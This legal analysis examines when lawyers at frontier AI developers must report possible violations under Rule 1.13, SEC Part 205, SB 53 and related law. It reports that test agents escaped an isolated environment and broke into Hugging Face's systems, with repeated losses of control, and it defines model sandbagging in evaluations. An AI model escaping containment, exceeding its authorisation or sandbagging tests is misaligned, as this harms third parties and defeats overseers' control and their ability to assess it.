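Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, forbids false statements of material fact, and statements that mislead by omitting a material fact, in connection with buying or selling securities. It applies to private companies raising money as well as listed ones. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements. A developer that has told investors nothing about biological weapons therefore does not violate that part just by keeping quiet about the evaluation, although other rules may require disclosure in a prospectus or annual report.

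The risk is greater once the company has made specific claims. Pao and colleagues describe an investor lawsuit against General Motors and its self-driving subsidiary Cruise, filed after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Executives had called the cars both "fully driverless" and "Level 4". The court found that investors would take "fully driverless" to mean only that the car had no safety driver in it, and dismissed claims based on that phrase. It let the "Level 4" claims proceed because an industry standard gives the term a technical definition. Cruise had also suggested in public that the car stopped on impact, though it had to give regulators the full account. The court compared the public statements with the regulatory record and found the difference enough for the investors to plead both falsity and intent.

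For an AI developer, "we take safety seriously" is close to "fully driverless", while a statement that no released model exceeds the company's biology threshold without the required safeguards is closer to "Level 4". If a prospectus contained the second statement and the company went ahead with the launch in the invented case, securities counsel would have a likely violation to report. Plaintiffs will also have more to compare with such statements because of the records that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require.

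### The board's duty of oversight

Directors can breach a duty to their company by failing to oversee it. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, the Court of Chancery set out this duty in *In re Caremark* (1996). The state's Supreme Court later explained that directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up any system for reporting problems, or set one up and then consciously ignore what it shows. Either way, the directors must have acted in bad faith, so a board that is merely slow or careless has not breached this duty.

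*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) applied the test to Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the shareholder's complaint, managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to continue, calling food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let shareholders pursue a similar claim against Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that the board treated the first crash as a public-relations problem. Because both courts were deciding only whether a lawsuit could continue, they assumed its factual allegations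 were true.

Preventing catastrophic misuse is probably mission critical for a company whose main product is a frontier model. This is less clear for Amazon, which sells many other things. Blue Bell and Boeing also operated under detailed safety regulation, and Delaware courts have been more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring legal compliance than for taking business risks. SB 53 and the RAISE Act strengthen an oversight claim against an AI developer's board because they give the developer laws to comply with.

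In the hypothetical case, nobody has told the board about the biology result, so the directors have not ignored it. But they may have breached their duty if they never set up a way to hear about such results. That breach would violate a legal obligation to the company under Rule 1.13(b) and could be a material breach of fiduciary duty under Part 205. Once counsel tells the board, the directors can no longer claim ignorance, and doing nothing becomes much harder to defend. Officers owe a related duty of oversight.

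### Whose violation is an AI agent's act?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test left an environment meant to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. He argued that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models do not carry out cyberattacks, including during testing (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November.

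According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI, by contrast, has described the incident as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". A spokesperson replied that the suit singles OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

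Rule 1.13(b) concerns what an officer, employee or other *person* associated with the organisation does or refuses to do. The agents are software, not legal persons, so OpenAI's lawyers would have to look at the people who designed the test, approved it or kept it running.

Computer-intrusion law is hard to apply to those people. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. If no employee meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, prosecutors would struggle to prove intent, and a court probably would not treat an agent's apparent goals as the company's intention. The case would be stronger against a manager who saw agents breaking into other companies' systems and let the run continue.

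The state's lawsuit avoids this problem because it relies on public nuisance and on California's ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices, neither of which requires proof that anyone intended a break-in. The California Department of Justice's complaint focuses on the company's own choices, alleging that OpenAI removed safeguards during testing, "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give.

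Most of SB 53's incident categories require death, bodily injury or catastrophic damage, and an intrusion into one company's servers would not ordinarily cause any of them. To show that OpenAI had to report the intrusion as a critical safety incident, the state would probably have to prove that the agents used deception to get past OpenAI's own controls, and that this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A claim that OpenAI failed to follow its published framework, or misled the public about it, would not depend on the incident categories.

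A lawyer at OpenAI who learned of the intrusion the following week would also have to consider timing. Rule 1.13(b) covers conduct that is under way or intended, so a completed break-in is not enough on its own. A manager's decision to restart the same test in the same environment could be enough, and so could a refusal to make a legally required report. At a listed developer, Part 205 also covers past violations and violations by the issuer itself, so the lawyer could report the company's conduct without first working out which employee was to blame. Part 205 extends to violations by an issuer's "agents" too, but the SEC used that word in 2003 for people and firms that act for a company, so it probably does not include software.

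### Six versions of the invented case

Suppose the developer in the invented case is incorporated in Delaware and is large enough for all of SB 53 to apply. The biology result is the same in each version below. "Violation" includes a violation that someone intends to commit.

| What changes | Violation? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The head of product will postpone the launch if the safeguards are not ready | None | The framework bars release without safeguards, and he intends to follow it |
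| He says he will launch on the planned date with no safeguards, and the framework stays as it is | Violation | He intends to make the company break its own framework, which SB 53 forbids |
| The framework requires "appropriate" safeguards, and he launches with half of those the safety team wanted | Arguable | The answer depends on what "appropriate" means and on how the company has applied it before |
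| Before the launch, the executives with authority over the framework remove the biology rule, then publish the change and their reasons within 30 days | None | SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework, provided the company's other public statements remain accurate |
| An executive who has read the evaluation announces that the model gives no help with biological weapons | Violation | The statement is false, and someone who knew the result could hardly have made it in good faith |
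| The safeguards are ready, but the board has never set up any way of hearing about dangerous capabilities | Arguable | The directors may have breached their duty of oversight, but only if they acted in bad faith |

On the original facts, the lawyer doesn't yet know which of the two versions applies, so she should ask the head of product what he intends.

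## Evidence: how strong it must be

A lawyer who has identified a possible violation must decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough to report. Under Part 205, the answer depends on how the SEC defines "evidence of a material violation". Suppose the developer in the invented case has listed its shares, and its securities counsel, whom Part 205 covers, reads the launch file.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

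An in-house lawyer must report if there is "credible evidence" from which "a prudent and competent attorney" would be unreasonable not to conclude that it is "reasonably likely" that a material violation has happened, is happening or is about to happen.

The SEC did not define "credible", a word that Susan Koniak and other academics had suggested in their comments on the draft rule. It did say that lawyers need not report "gossip, hearsay, [or] innuendo", a phrase it borrowed from New York City's bar association. "Hearsay" is better read here as rumour than in the trial lawyer's sense, which can include any second-hand account. In-house counsel learn almost everything from such accounts, and an evaluation summary is usually one of them. An evaluation report that sets out its method and data is credible evidence, but a remark in the lift that "the bio numbers look bad" is only a good reason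 for counsel to ask for the report.

The double negative in Part 205 matters when competent lawyers could disagree. Counsel must report only if it would be unreasonable *not* to conclude that a violation is reasonably likely. Suppose ten competent lawyers read the launch file, and six conclude that a violation is reasonably likely while four, for sound reasons, do not. Counsel would have to report if the test were what most reasonable lawyers would conclude. Under Part 205 she does not have to, because the four lawyers' view is also reasonable. The SEC explained that the wording allows for "a range of conduct in which an attorney may engage without being unreasonable".

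FindLaw's *SEC Implements Attorney Conduct Rules*, by two practitioners, explains that the test is objective, so the lawyer's own belief does not decide whether she must report. A lawyer who sincerely believes that the head of product would never break the safety framework must still report if no competent lawyer who had read his emails would agree.

"Under the circumstances" makes the test less rigid. The SEC looks at the circumstances at the time the lawyer decides whether to report. They may include:

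- her professional skills, background and experience
- the time pressure she is under
- her previous experience with the client and familiarity with it
- whether she can consult other lawyers

A securities lawyer with no scientific training who receives a 90-page biology evaluation the evening before a launch therefore has more room for error than a colleague who has reviewed five such evaluations and has a week to read this one. Familiarity with the company can also leave a lawyer less room for error. If she knows that the head of product ignored the framework at the last launch, she has less reason to assume he will follow it this time.

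The SEC intended "reasonably likely" to mean the same as in a rule it had just adopted on off-balance-sheet arrangements. The term means more than a mere possibility, but the SEC said that a violation need not be "more likely than not", so a lawyer may have to report a violation that she thinks probably has not happened. The double negative raises the threshold, however, because the evidence must be clear enough that no reasonable lawyer would deny even this modest likelihood.

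The SEC's list of circumstances does not include how serious the violation would be. The SEC does include severity among the factors a lawyer may weigh later, when she judges the company's response to her report. The list of circumstances is not exhaustive, so counsel could argue that a prudent lawyer acts on weaker evidence when the subject is a biological weapon. But the test in the definition is how likely a violation is, and higher stakes do not make one more likely.

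### The dispute over the threshold

The SEC's first draft defined the evidence as information that would lead a lawyer reasonably to believe that a material violation had occurred, was occurring or was about to occur. Nearly all the practising lawyers who commented thought this would force them to report too readily. According to the SEC, they wanted the duty to begin only when the lawyer actually believed there was a violation. The law firm Chadbourne & Parke proposed that the lawyer must "know" of the violation, and the American Bar Association also recommended a knowledge standard. Sullivan & Cromwell wanted the duty to depend on the lawyer's own judgement of the information she was consciously aware of.

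Another firm, Cleary, Gottlieb, Steen & Hamilton, argued that any trigger lower than the one it favoured would be ambiguous, would be applied inconsistently by lawyers, and would "chill" their relationship with clients. At an AI developer, a head of product who expects counsel to report every doubt may stop sending counsel the launch file, while an evaluator who wants the launch delayed still has a strong reason to talk to counsel. One commenter also feared that the SEC would punish lawyers for failing to draw an inference that became obvious only later.

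A few commenters, including some practising lawyers, thought the draft set the threshold too high. John Bullock argued that lawyers should report whatever a responsible corporate officer would want to know, so that the company could investigate. He would have required only "some credible information" that a violation may have occurred. The case for a low threshold is strongest at the first step, a report to the chief legal officer, because nobody is publicly accused and a phone call may resolve the matter.

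Many legal scholars liked the idea of requiring stronger evidence at each step. Richard Painter suggested that a "possible" violation should go to the chief legal officer and a "likely" one to the full board or a special compliance committee. Only a "highly likely" or nearly certain violation would require the lawyer to resign and notify the SEC, a step that the agency had proposed but left out of the final rule. His scheme requires more evidence as the consequences grow more serious, but the lawyer has to distinguish between the three levels of likelihood, often with incomplete facts.

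Koniak and her colleagues stressed the difference between a violation and evidence of one. Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act supports this distinction, because it requires the SEC to make lawyers report "evidence of a material violation". If a lawyer could wait until she was convinced, she would be reporting her conclusion, and the company would hear about the evidence much later.

For a first report, the SEC kept an objective standard, added the word "credible" and lowered the required likelihood. It rejected actual knowledge as "too high" a threshold. It also rejected a test under which the lawyer would report only if she had concluded there was a violation and no reasonable fact-finder could disagree. In response to concerns that lawyers would be judged in hindsight, the SEC said the duty does not arise from circumstances whose meaning becomes clear only later.

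The SEC had the stronger argument against a purely subjective test of belief. Such a test would favour lawyers who avoid drawing conclusions, and an enforcement lawyer would struggle to prove what those lawyers had actually believed. But the practitioners' complaint about inconsistency has some merit, because two careful lawyers can interpret "reasonably likely" differently.

### What an evaluation is evidence of

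A dangerous capability is not in itself a violation, so counsel normally needs evidence about the company as well as the model, such as what the company's safety framework requires, which safeguards are ready and what the head of product intends to do. An email in which the head of product says he will launch without the safeguards may be stronger evidence of a violation than the model's result on a biology test.

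Some of that evidence can come from a compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a developer is following its own safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, suggest that a reviewer could turn the framework into a list of controls and check whether the company has put each in place. A finding that a required control is missing would be fairly direct evidence of a breach. But they also warn that employees may censor themselves and that inaccurate results may create a false sense of security. A clean review therefore gives counsel little reassurance if they have an email that contradicts it.

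For some violations, the test result matters more than whether the model has the capability. If an executive tells investors that testing found no sign of biological risk, a positive result makes the statement false, even if later tests show it was a false alarm. When the violation depends on the capability itself, counsel has to consider how strongly the result shows that the model has it.

The strength of a positive result depends largely on the kind of test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes automated tests, which measure a proxy for the dangerous capability, from "deep dives" such as expert testing or laboratory studies. For automated tests, OpenAI sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. Its advisory group then weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and can ask for a deep dive before it decides. OpenAI's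 *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that some evaluations can help to rule a capability out, but that a model that passes them has not necessarily reached the threshold. A high score on questions about laboratory technique is credible evidence, but a positive result from a study in which novices do the laboratory work is much stronger. The launch file should show counsel which kind of test produced the result.

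An uplift trial with too few participants may be inconclusive about whether the model helped them. Such a trial adds little evidence that the model has the dangerous capability, but it does not rule the capability out, and any worrying results from earlier tests still stand. If the framework requires the company to finish its assessment before release, however, launching after an inconclusive trial could itself be a breach, and the launch date would be good evidence that a breach is about to happen.

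A test may have understated what the model can do because the model refused many questions or "sandbagged", which means performing differently in a test than in real use. Where OpenAI finds sandbagging, it plans either to test in a way that overcomes it or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's capability. A general doubt about testing is not enough for counsel to have to report, because any evaluation might miss something and every reassuring result would then be reportable. A specific flaw is stronger evidence. If the test log shows that the model refused half the biology questions, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. If a manager cites that score to justify the launch, counsel has reason to look harder at what the manager is doing.

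**Evaluators who disagree.** The company's biology team may believe the model has crossed the threshold while an outside evaluator disagrees. Counsel cannot settle the science, but she can ask whether both tested the same version of the model, whether it refused questions and what else each had access to. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators have typically tested models through an external interface. Such access can work well for measuring a capability, since some developers give evaluators versions without the usual refusals, but it is much less useful for checking whether safeguards inside the company work.

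Even evaluators who work on site can lack important evidence. The research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July attack on Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues note that they could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

If half of a competent team of evaluators believes that the model has the capability, its presence is more than a mere possibility. The split among the evaluators therefore does not mean that lawyers could reasonably differ about reporting. A lawyer who waits for the evaluators to agree is applying a stricter standard than Part 205 requires.

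### What the Astra classification proves

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI is probably not an issuer, so Part 205 probably did not apply to its lawyers. If a listed developer made the same announcement, its lawyers would have to decide what the announcement proved.

A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI based its conclusion in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on expert assessments and on internal evaluations from the previous few days, which it called preliminary.

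A developer might say it "cannot rule out" a capability whether the chance that the model has it is 2% or 70%. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. A classification made on that basis alone shows only that the capability is possible, and Part 205 requires more. If the classification were enough to trigger a report, cautious developers would produce more reportable evidence than careless ones, which would give companies a reason to stop being cautious.

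The August announcement went further. OpenAI also reported "significant advancements" in coding and cybersecurity, and performance strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. A prudent lawyer who read the underlying results would probably have had to accept that the capability was reasonably likely.

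She would still have needed evidence of a violation. The 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* says that once a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI should halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI said it was tightening its controls and pausing internal Astra work that did not yet meet them. The announcement does not prove that continuing the rest of the work breached the framework. That depends on whether a model that *may* have reached the Critical level counts as having reached it, and on whether the new controls were the ones the framework called for.

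Counsel would also have had to check which document created a legal obligation. OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California's SB 53, so a departure from the *Preparedness Framework* would not automatically violate the law's requirement that a developer follow its designated framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company said in August it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, so a lawyer would have needed the version in force on the relevant day.

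By 1 September the evidence was much stronger, and OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen test material during training, which would inflate its score, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

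Together, these results are stronger evidence than a single score, but they show only what Astra can do under particular conditions. OpenAI notes that its published benchmark results reflect a special access programme for security work, not the ordinary product. Two days later, according to its *Safety overview*, OpenAI released Astra as a Critical model with stronger protections. The framework allows such a release if the safeguards are good enough.

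Under the SEC's approach to timing, the September finding would not show that a lawyer who decided against reporting on 7 August had been unreasonable. If later tests had cleared Astra, a report made in August would still have been justified. But the lawyer could not rely on her August decision indefinitely, because she would have to consider each new result.

### An invented calculation

Evidence of a capability differs from evidence of a violation, as an example with invented numbers can show. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 10% chance that the model in the invented case can give novices substantial help with a biological weapon. The evaluation detects the capability in 80% of models that have it and gives a false positive for 20% of models that do not.

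Imagine 1,000 such models. One hundred have the capability, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 900 that do not have it, 180 also test positive. That makes 260 positive results, of which 80 are correct:

80 ÷ (80 + 180) ≈ 31%

A positive result has tripled the probability that the model has the capability, but the model still probably lacks it. A negative result would have reduced the probability to about 3%, so this evaluation is better at ruling the capability out than at proving it. The *Preparedness Framework* aims for high "recall", the share of dangerous models that the test catches (here 80%), and high "precision", the share of positive results that are correct (here only 31%).

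The next step is to multiply by the chance that releasing a model with this capability would break the law. For simplicity, we assume that releasing a model without it would be lawful. The table gives the resulting chance of a violation.

| Evidence about the model | Chance of the capability | If release has a 10% chance of being unlawful | If 50% | If 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One negative test | 3% | 0.3% | 1% | 2% |
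| One positive test | 31% | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| Two positive tests | 64% | 6% | 32% | 58% |

Neither Part 205 nor the SEC's 2003 release sets a percentage. A 58% chance is clearly enough, since it means more likely than not. A 28% chance is well above a mere possibility, and counsel would struggle to defend not reporting it. At 15%, competent lawyers could reasonably disagree, so the rule's double negative means counsel does not have to report. A 3% chance looks like a mere possibility. Other lawyers might draw these lines elsewhere, and nobody should treat 20% or 25% as a safe limit.

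The inputs are uncertain too. If the chance before testing had been 30% instead of 10%, one positive result would raise it to 63%. The figure for two positive tests assumes that their errors are independent, but the errors are not independent if both tests used the same leaked questions. If two equally good, independent tests disagree, their results cancel out and the chance returns to 10%. Developers may also have little basis for estimating how often an evaluation is wrong, because few models' true capabilities are known.

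Counsel can do little to improve the scientific estimate, but she can do much more to improve the legal one by reading the framework and asking the head of product whether he will wait for the safeguards. If the framework clearly forbids the launch and he says he will go ahead regardless, the chance that release would be unlawful if the model has the capability approaches 100%, and the overall chance of a violation approaches 31%.

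The framework's wording could make a violation much more likely. If it requires the safeguards whenever the company "cannot rule out" the capability, the positive test triggers that requirement whether or not the model really has the capability, so the 31% no longer matters. If the head of product still intends to launch without the safeguards, a violation is close to certain.

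## Knowledge: what the lawyer must be aware of

A lawyer's reporting duties depend on what she herself knows, so strong evidence in the company's files does not oblige her to report if she has never come across it. The rules differ on how much she must know.

### "Knows", "should know" and "becomes aware"

The American Bar Association's version of Rule 1.13(b) applies to a lawyer who "knows" of a violation. The model rules define this as actual knowledge, which a disciplinary panel may infer from the circumstances. A lawyer who replied to the launch file with a question about the biology result will therefore have difficulty convincing a panel that she did not understand the file. The comment to Rule 1.13 adds that a lawyer "cannot ignore the obvious".

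A lawyer has constructive knowledge of a fact if a careful lawyer in her position would have known it, whether or not she did. By contrast, a panel that infers knowledge from the circumstances finds that she actually knew. The wording of Rule 1.13 suggests that constructive knowledge is not enough under paragraph (b). That paragraph uses only the word "knows", whereas paragraph (f), on when lawyers must explain whom they represent, covers a lawyer who "knows or reasonably should know" that the organisation's interests are adverse to those of the person she is dealing with.

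The model rule is less clear about what the lawyer has to know. On its most natural reading, she must know what someone is doing or intends to do, that it is a violation, and that it is likely to injure the organisation substantially. Under this reading, ignorance of the law would excuse a lawyer from reporting, since she could admit to having read every email about a plan and still say she never realised it was illegal.

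California's version of the rule closes much of that gap. The lawyer must actually know what the person is doing or intends to do, but it is enough that she reasonably should know that the conduct is a violation and is likely to cause substantial injury. She reasonably should know whatever a reasonably prudent and competent lawyer would find out, so she may have to look something up. California's rule will govern many of the lawyers discussed here, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in the state.

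Part 205 applies when a lawyer "becomes aware" of evidence of a material violation. She must have seen or heard the evidence herself, but she does not have to know that anyone has broken the law.

| What the lawyer must know | Model Rule 1.13(b) | California Rule 1.13(b) | Part 205 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conduct | Actual knowledge | Actual knowledge | Awareness of evidence |
| That it is a violation | Actual knowledge, on the most natural reading | Knows or reasonably should know | No knowledge needed; an objective test of what the evidence shows |
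| That it will probably cause substantial injury | Actual knowledge, on the most natural reading | Knows or reasonably should know | No separate element |

Suppose the head of product in the invented case tells the product team's lawyer by email that he will launch without the safeguards. She has never read SB 53 and thinks the safety framework is only company policy. She could argue under the model rule that she does not know of a violation, although her ignorance might breach her separate duty of competence. That argument fails under California's rule, because a competent product lawyer at a large frontier developer would have checked the statute.

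Knowledge also requires more certainty than evidence does. In the previous section's hypothetical calculation, a 28% chance of a violation was probably enough for a report under Part 205, but a lawyer who sees a 28% chance of a violation does not "know" of one. But if the framework requires safeguards whenever the company "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, counsel can know that a launch without them would breach the framework, even without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

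### The result, its meaning and the law

The launch file might contain the line "Helpful-only checkpoint: novices completed 11 of 16 steps, controls 5." A lawyer who reads it knows that the file contains those numbers. She may not know that a "helpful-only checkpoint" is a version of the model that rarely refuses, or whether a six-step gap counts as the substantial help that the framework describes. Even after an evaluator explains both points, the lawyer still has to work out whether launching the model would be unlawful.

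The evaluator is the expert on what the result means and the lawyer is the expert on whether the launch is legal, so problems arise when either relies on the other for an opinion outside the other's expertise. If an evaluator writes that the launch is "illegal under SB 53", the lawyer does not know of a violation just because he said so, but she has good reason to read the statute that day. She also cannot rely on his opinion if he writes that the launch is legal.

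Rule 1.1 of the model rules requires competence, which includes the thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably needs, and its comment treats looking into the facts of a problem as part of this duty. A product lawyer must therefore understand the result of a biology evaluation well enough to apply the framework to it, though she does not have to be able to run the evaluation. Under the comment to Rule 2.1, on the lawyer as adviser, she should recommend consulting a professional in another field where a competent lawyer would do so. If nobody on the launch team can explain the biology result, she should ask for someone who can before she advises on the release.

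The lawyer can normally accept a qualified evaluator's reading of a result in his own field. That reliance becomes harder to defend if he tested an earlier version of the model, if his summary contradicts the data on the next page, or if his manager is pressing for the launch. Relying on a manager's paraphrase is also risky. If the head of product tells her that "the bio team is comfortable", she knows only what he says about the team, and she can check it by sending the team a short message.

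If she does all this and the evaluator mistakenly assures her in writing that the model is below the threshold, she did not know of the capability. California's rule should not change this, because a competent lawyer would not have discovered the evaluator's scientific mistake.

### The reported legal approval at OpenAI

A manager can also misreport what the lawyers have said. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described such an episode in a sworn video deposition shown in court in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said Sam Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "No". The Verge's account, reproduced in techyes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026), adds that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined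 OpenAI as its general counsel.

The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to diyhaven858's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, a copy of a Gizmodo report. Murati testified that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing" and called this a "misalignment" between them.

Murati's testimony is first-hand evidence of what Altman told her and what Kwon said when she asked him. It is weaker evidence that Altman lied, because he might have misunderstood Kwon or treated a qualified answer as a firm one. Murati clearly took a less charitable view. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". She also described her criticism as "completely management related".

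Altman testified the following week. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that he said Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, and that Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility, citing testimony from Murati and others. Any response he gave to the claim about legal approval does not seem to have been widely reported, so Murati's account should be treated as sworn but contested.

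If Murati's account is right, Kwon learned from her question that Altman, the chief executive, had attributed a decision to the legal department that it had not made. That probably did not oblige Kwon to report up under Rule 1.13(b). SB 53 did not exist when OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, and skipping an internal review did not in itself break the law. Misleading a senior colleague about legal advice could breach an officer's duty to the company, but Kwon would have had to report it only if he knew that Altman had done so deliberately and that substantial injury to the company was likely.

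The same conversation in 2026 could have a different result. If a company's published framework requires a safety board to review a model before release, a general counsel who learns that an executive is falsely claiming legal approval to avoid the review knows of an intended breach of SB 53. If he corrects the executive and the executive carries on, he can no longer assume a misunderstanding. Murati's check also shows how easily a company can prevent the problem. A rule that legal approval counts only if a named lawyer has given it in writing would leave little room for conflicting accounts of whether the lawyers approved.

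### Deliberate ignorance and the duty to inquire

If knowledge creates a duty to report, a lawyer may be tempted to avoid learning about dangerous capabilities. Courts, however, have long treated some forms of ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that such "willful blindness" requires a person to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

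A lawyer would meet both conditions if an evaluator told her that the biology result was "well over the line" and she then asked the product team to remove the biology section from her copy of the launch file. A lawyer who receives forty launch files in a month and misses one attachment has been careless, and perhaps incompetent, but she has not deliberately avoided learning anything. A lawyer who opens the file, sees the heading "Threshold exceeded" and closes it again is a harder case, but a panel could reasonably infer that she knew what the next page contained.

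*Global-Tech* doesn't bind disciplinary panels, but the American Bar Association's ethics committee took a similar approach in Formal Opinion 491, issued in 2020. The opinion concerns Rule 1.2(d), which forbids lawyers to help a client with conduct they know is criminal or fraudulent. Under the opinion, if facts the lawyer already knows establish a high probability that the client wants to use her services for a crime or fraud, she must inquire further before helping. If she doesn't, she may be found to have known what she avoided learning.

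Suppose an executive asks product counsel to approve an announcement that testing found no sign of biological risk, but the lawyer has already seen a test result that did show one. Opinion 491 would require her to ask questions before approving the announcement. The opinion gives her less guidance if she only suspects that the head of product will launch without the safeguards, because a breach of SB 53 that carries only a civil penalty may be neither a crime nor a fraud, and her work may not be helping him commit it.

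Neither reporting rule contains a general duty to investigate. Rule 1.13(b) applies only once a lawyer has knowledge, and Part 205 places the duty to inquire on the chief legal officer who receives a report, not on the lawyer who makes it. Part 205's objective test applies only to evidence a lawyer has come across, so it does little to address documents she leaves unread.

Competence is a more workable limit on what a lawyer must find out than a general duty to investigate. A lawyer assigned to review a launch has to read what a proper review requires, which for a frontier model includes the evaluation summary. A trademark lawyer who has approved only the model's name does not have to ask for it. The argument for a wider duty is that a company can otherwise protect itself by keeping its lawyers away from the safety team. But a general duty would require lawyers to search systems they don't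 understand for problems nobody has mentioned, and evaluators might start to treat them as police officers.

### When an employee's knowledge becomes the company's

Ordinary agency law treats a company as knowing what its employees learn if the information matters to their jobs. An evaluator's job is to find out what the model can do, so in the invented case the company probably knew about the biology result on the same day the evaluator did. The main exception is when an employee acts against the company for his own purposes. If a competitor had bribed the evaluator to hide the result, his knowledge would probably not count as the company's.

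The law does not attribute the company's knowledge to the lawyer, so neither reporting duty begins just because a colleague knows about a dangerous capability. In an oversight claim, an evaluator's knowledge does not show that the directors ignored a warning.

The evaluator's knowledge can still turn a statement into a violation. If the company claims publicly that its model poses no biological risk after its own biology team found the opposite, it will struggle to show that the claim was reasonable and made in good faith, as SB 53's exemption requires. For fraud, many courts look at the state of mind of the person who made or approved the statement, so a press officer's honest mistake might not become the company's fraud merely because an evaluator knew better. Courts disagree about which other employees' states of mind count, and it is harder still to establish fraud by combining pieces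 of information known to different departments.

A lawyer is also an agent of the company, so what she learns about the launch can count as the company's knowledge. That gives the company a practical reason to want her to report up. If she reads the biology result and does nothing, a court may later find that the company knew, even though nobody with the power to stop the launch had heard about the result.

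### Written records

Most disputes about what a lawyer knew depend on records. An email shows when she received a result, the file system may show when she opened it, and her margin comments show which page she read. Records can prompt action, because a manager who has received a written warning knows that someone may later ask what he did about it. They also protect a lawyer who reported a result and was ignored.

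Employees who expect to see their messages in court may stop writing them, and a company may encourage them to call instead. The SEC's first draft of Part 205 would have imposed documentation requirements on lawyers and issuers, but the final rule dropped them. A covered lawyer can therefore report orally, though she may then find it hard to prove that she did.

Some legal advice about writing is ordinary. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) argues that lawyers routinely review drafts for language an opponent could distort, such as one employee's guess presented as the company's conclusion, and tell staff who are not lawyers to avoid phrases like "this is negligence". An evaluator at an AI developer could follow this advice without losing any information about the model, by reporting what the novices achieved and how certain he is, and leaving out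 his view of the company's liability.

The lawyer goes much further if she asks him to remove the finding. *What Would You Do?* (Morgan and Srinivasan, 2025), a presentation for in-house counsel, explains that California forbids lawyers to destroy or conceal material with potential evidentiary value, or to advise anyone else to do so. Her request would also be strong evidence that she had read and understood the result.

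### The rulings on Meta's research

Courts have recently disagreed about when editing becomes concealment. The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 under the District's consumer protection law. During the case Meta handed over four documents, dated from November 2022 to July 2023, in which its researchers discussed advice from its lawyers. Meta later took the documents back, claiming attorney-client privilege.

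Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia described the four documents in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, issued on 23 October 2025. In two of them, researchers relayed advice to remove findings that showed Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use the findings. A third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth recounted legal advice on a presentation that the researchers had planned to give Meta's executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

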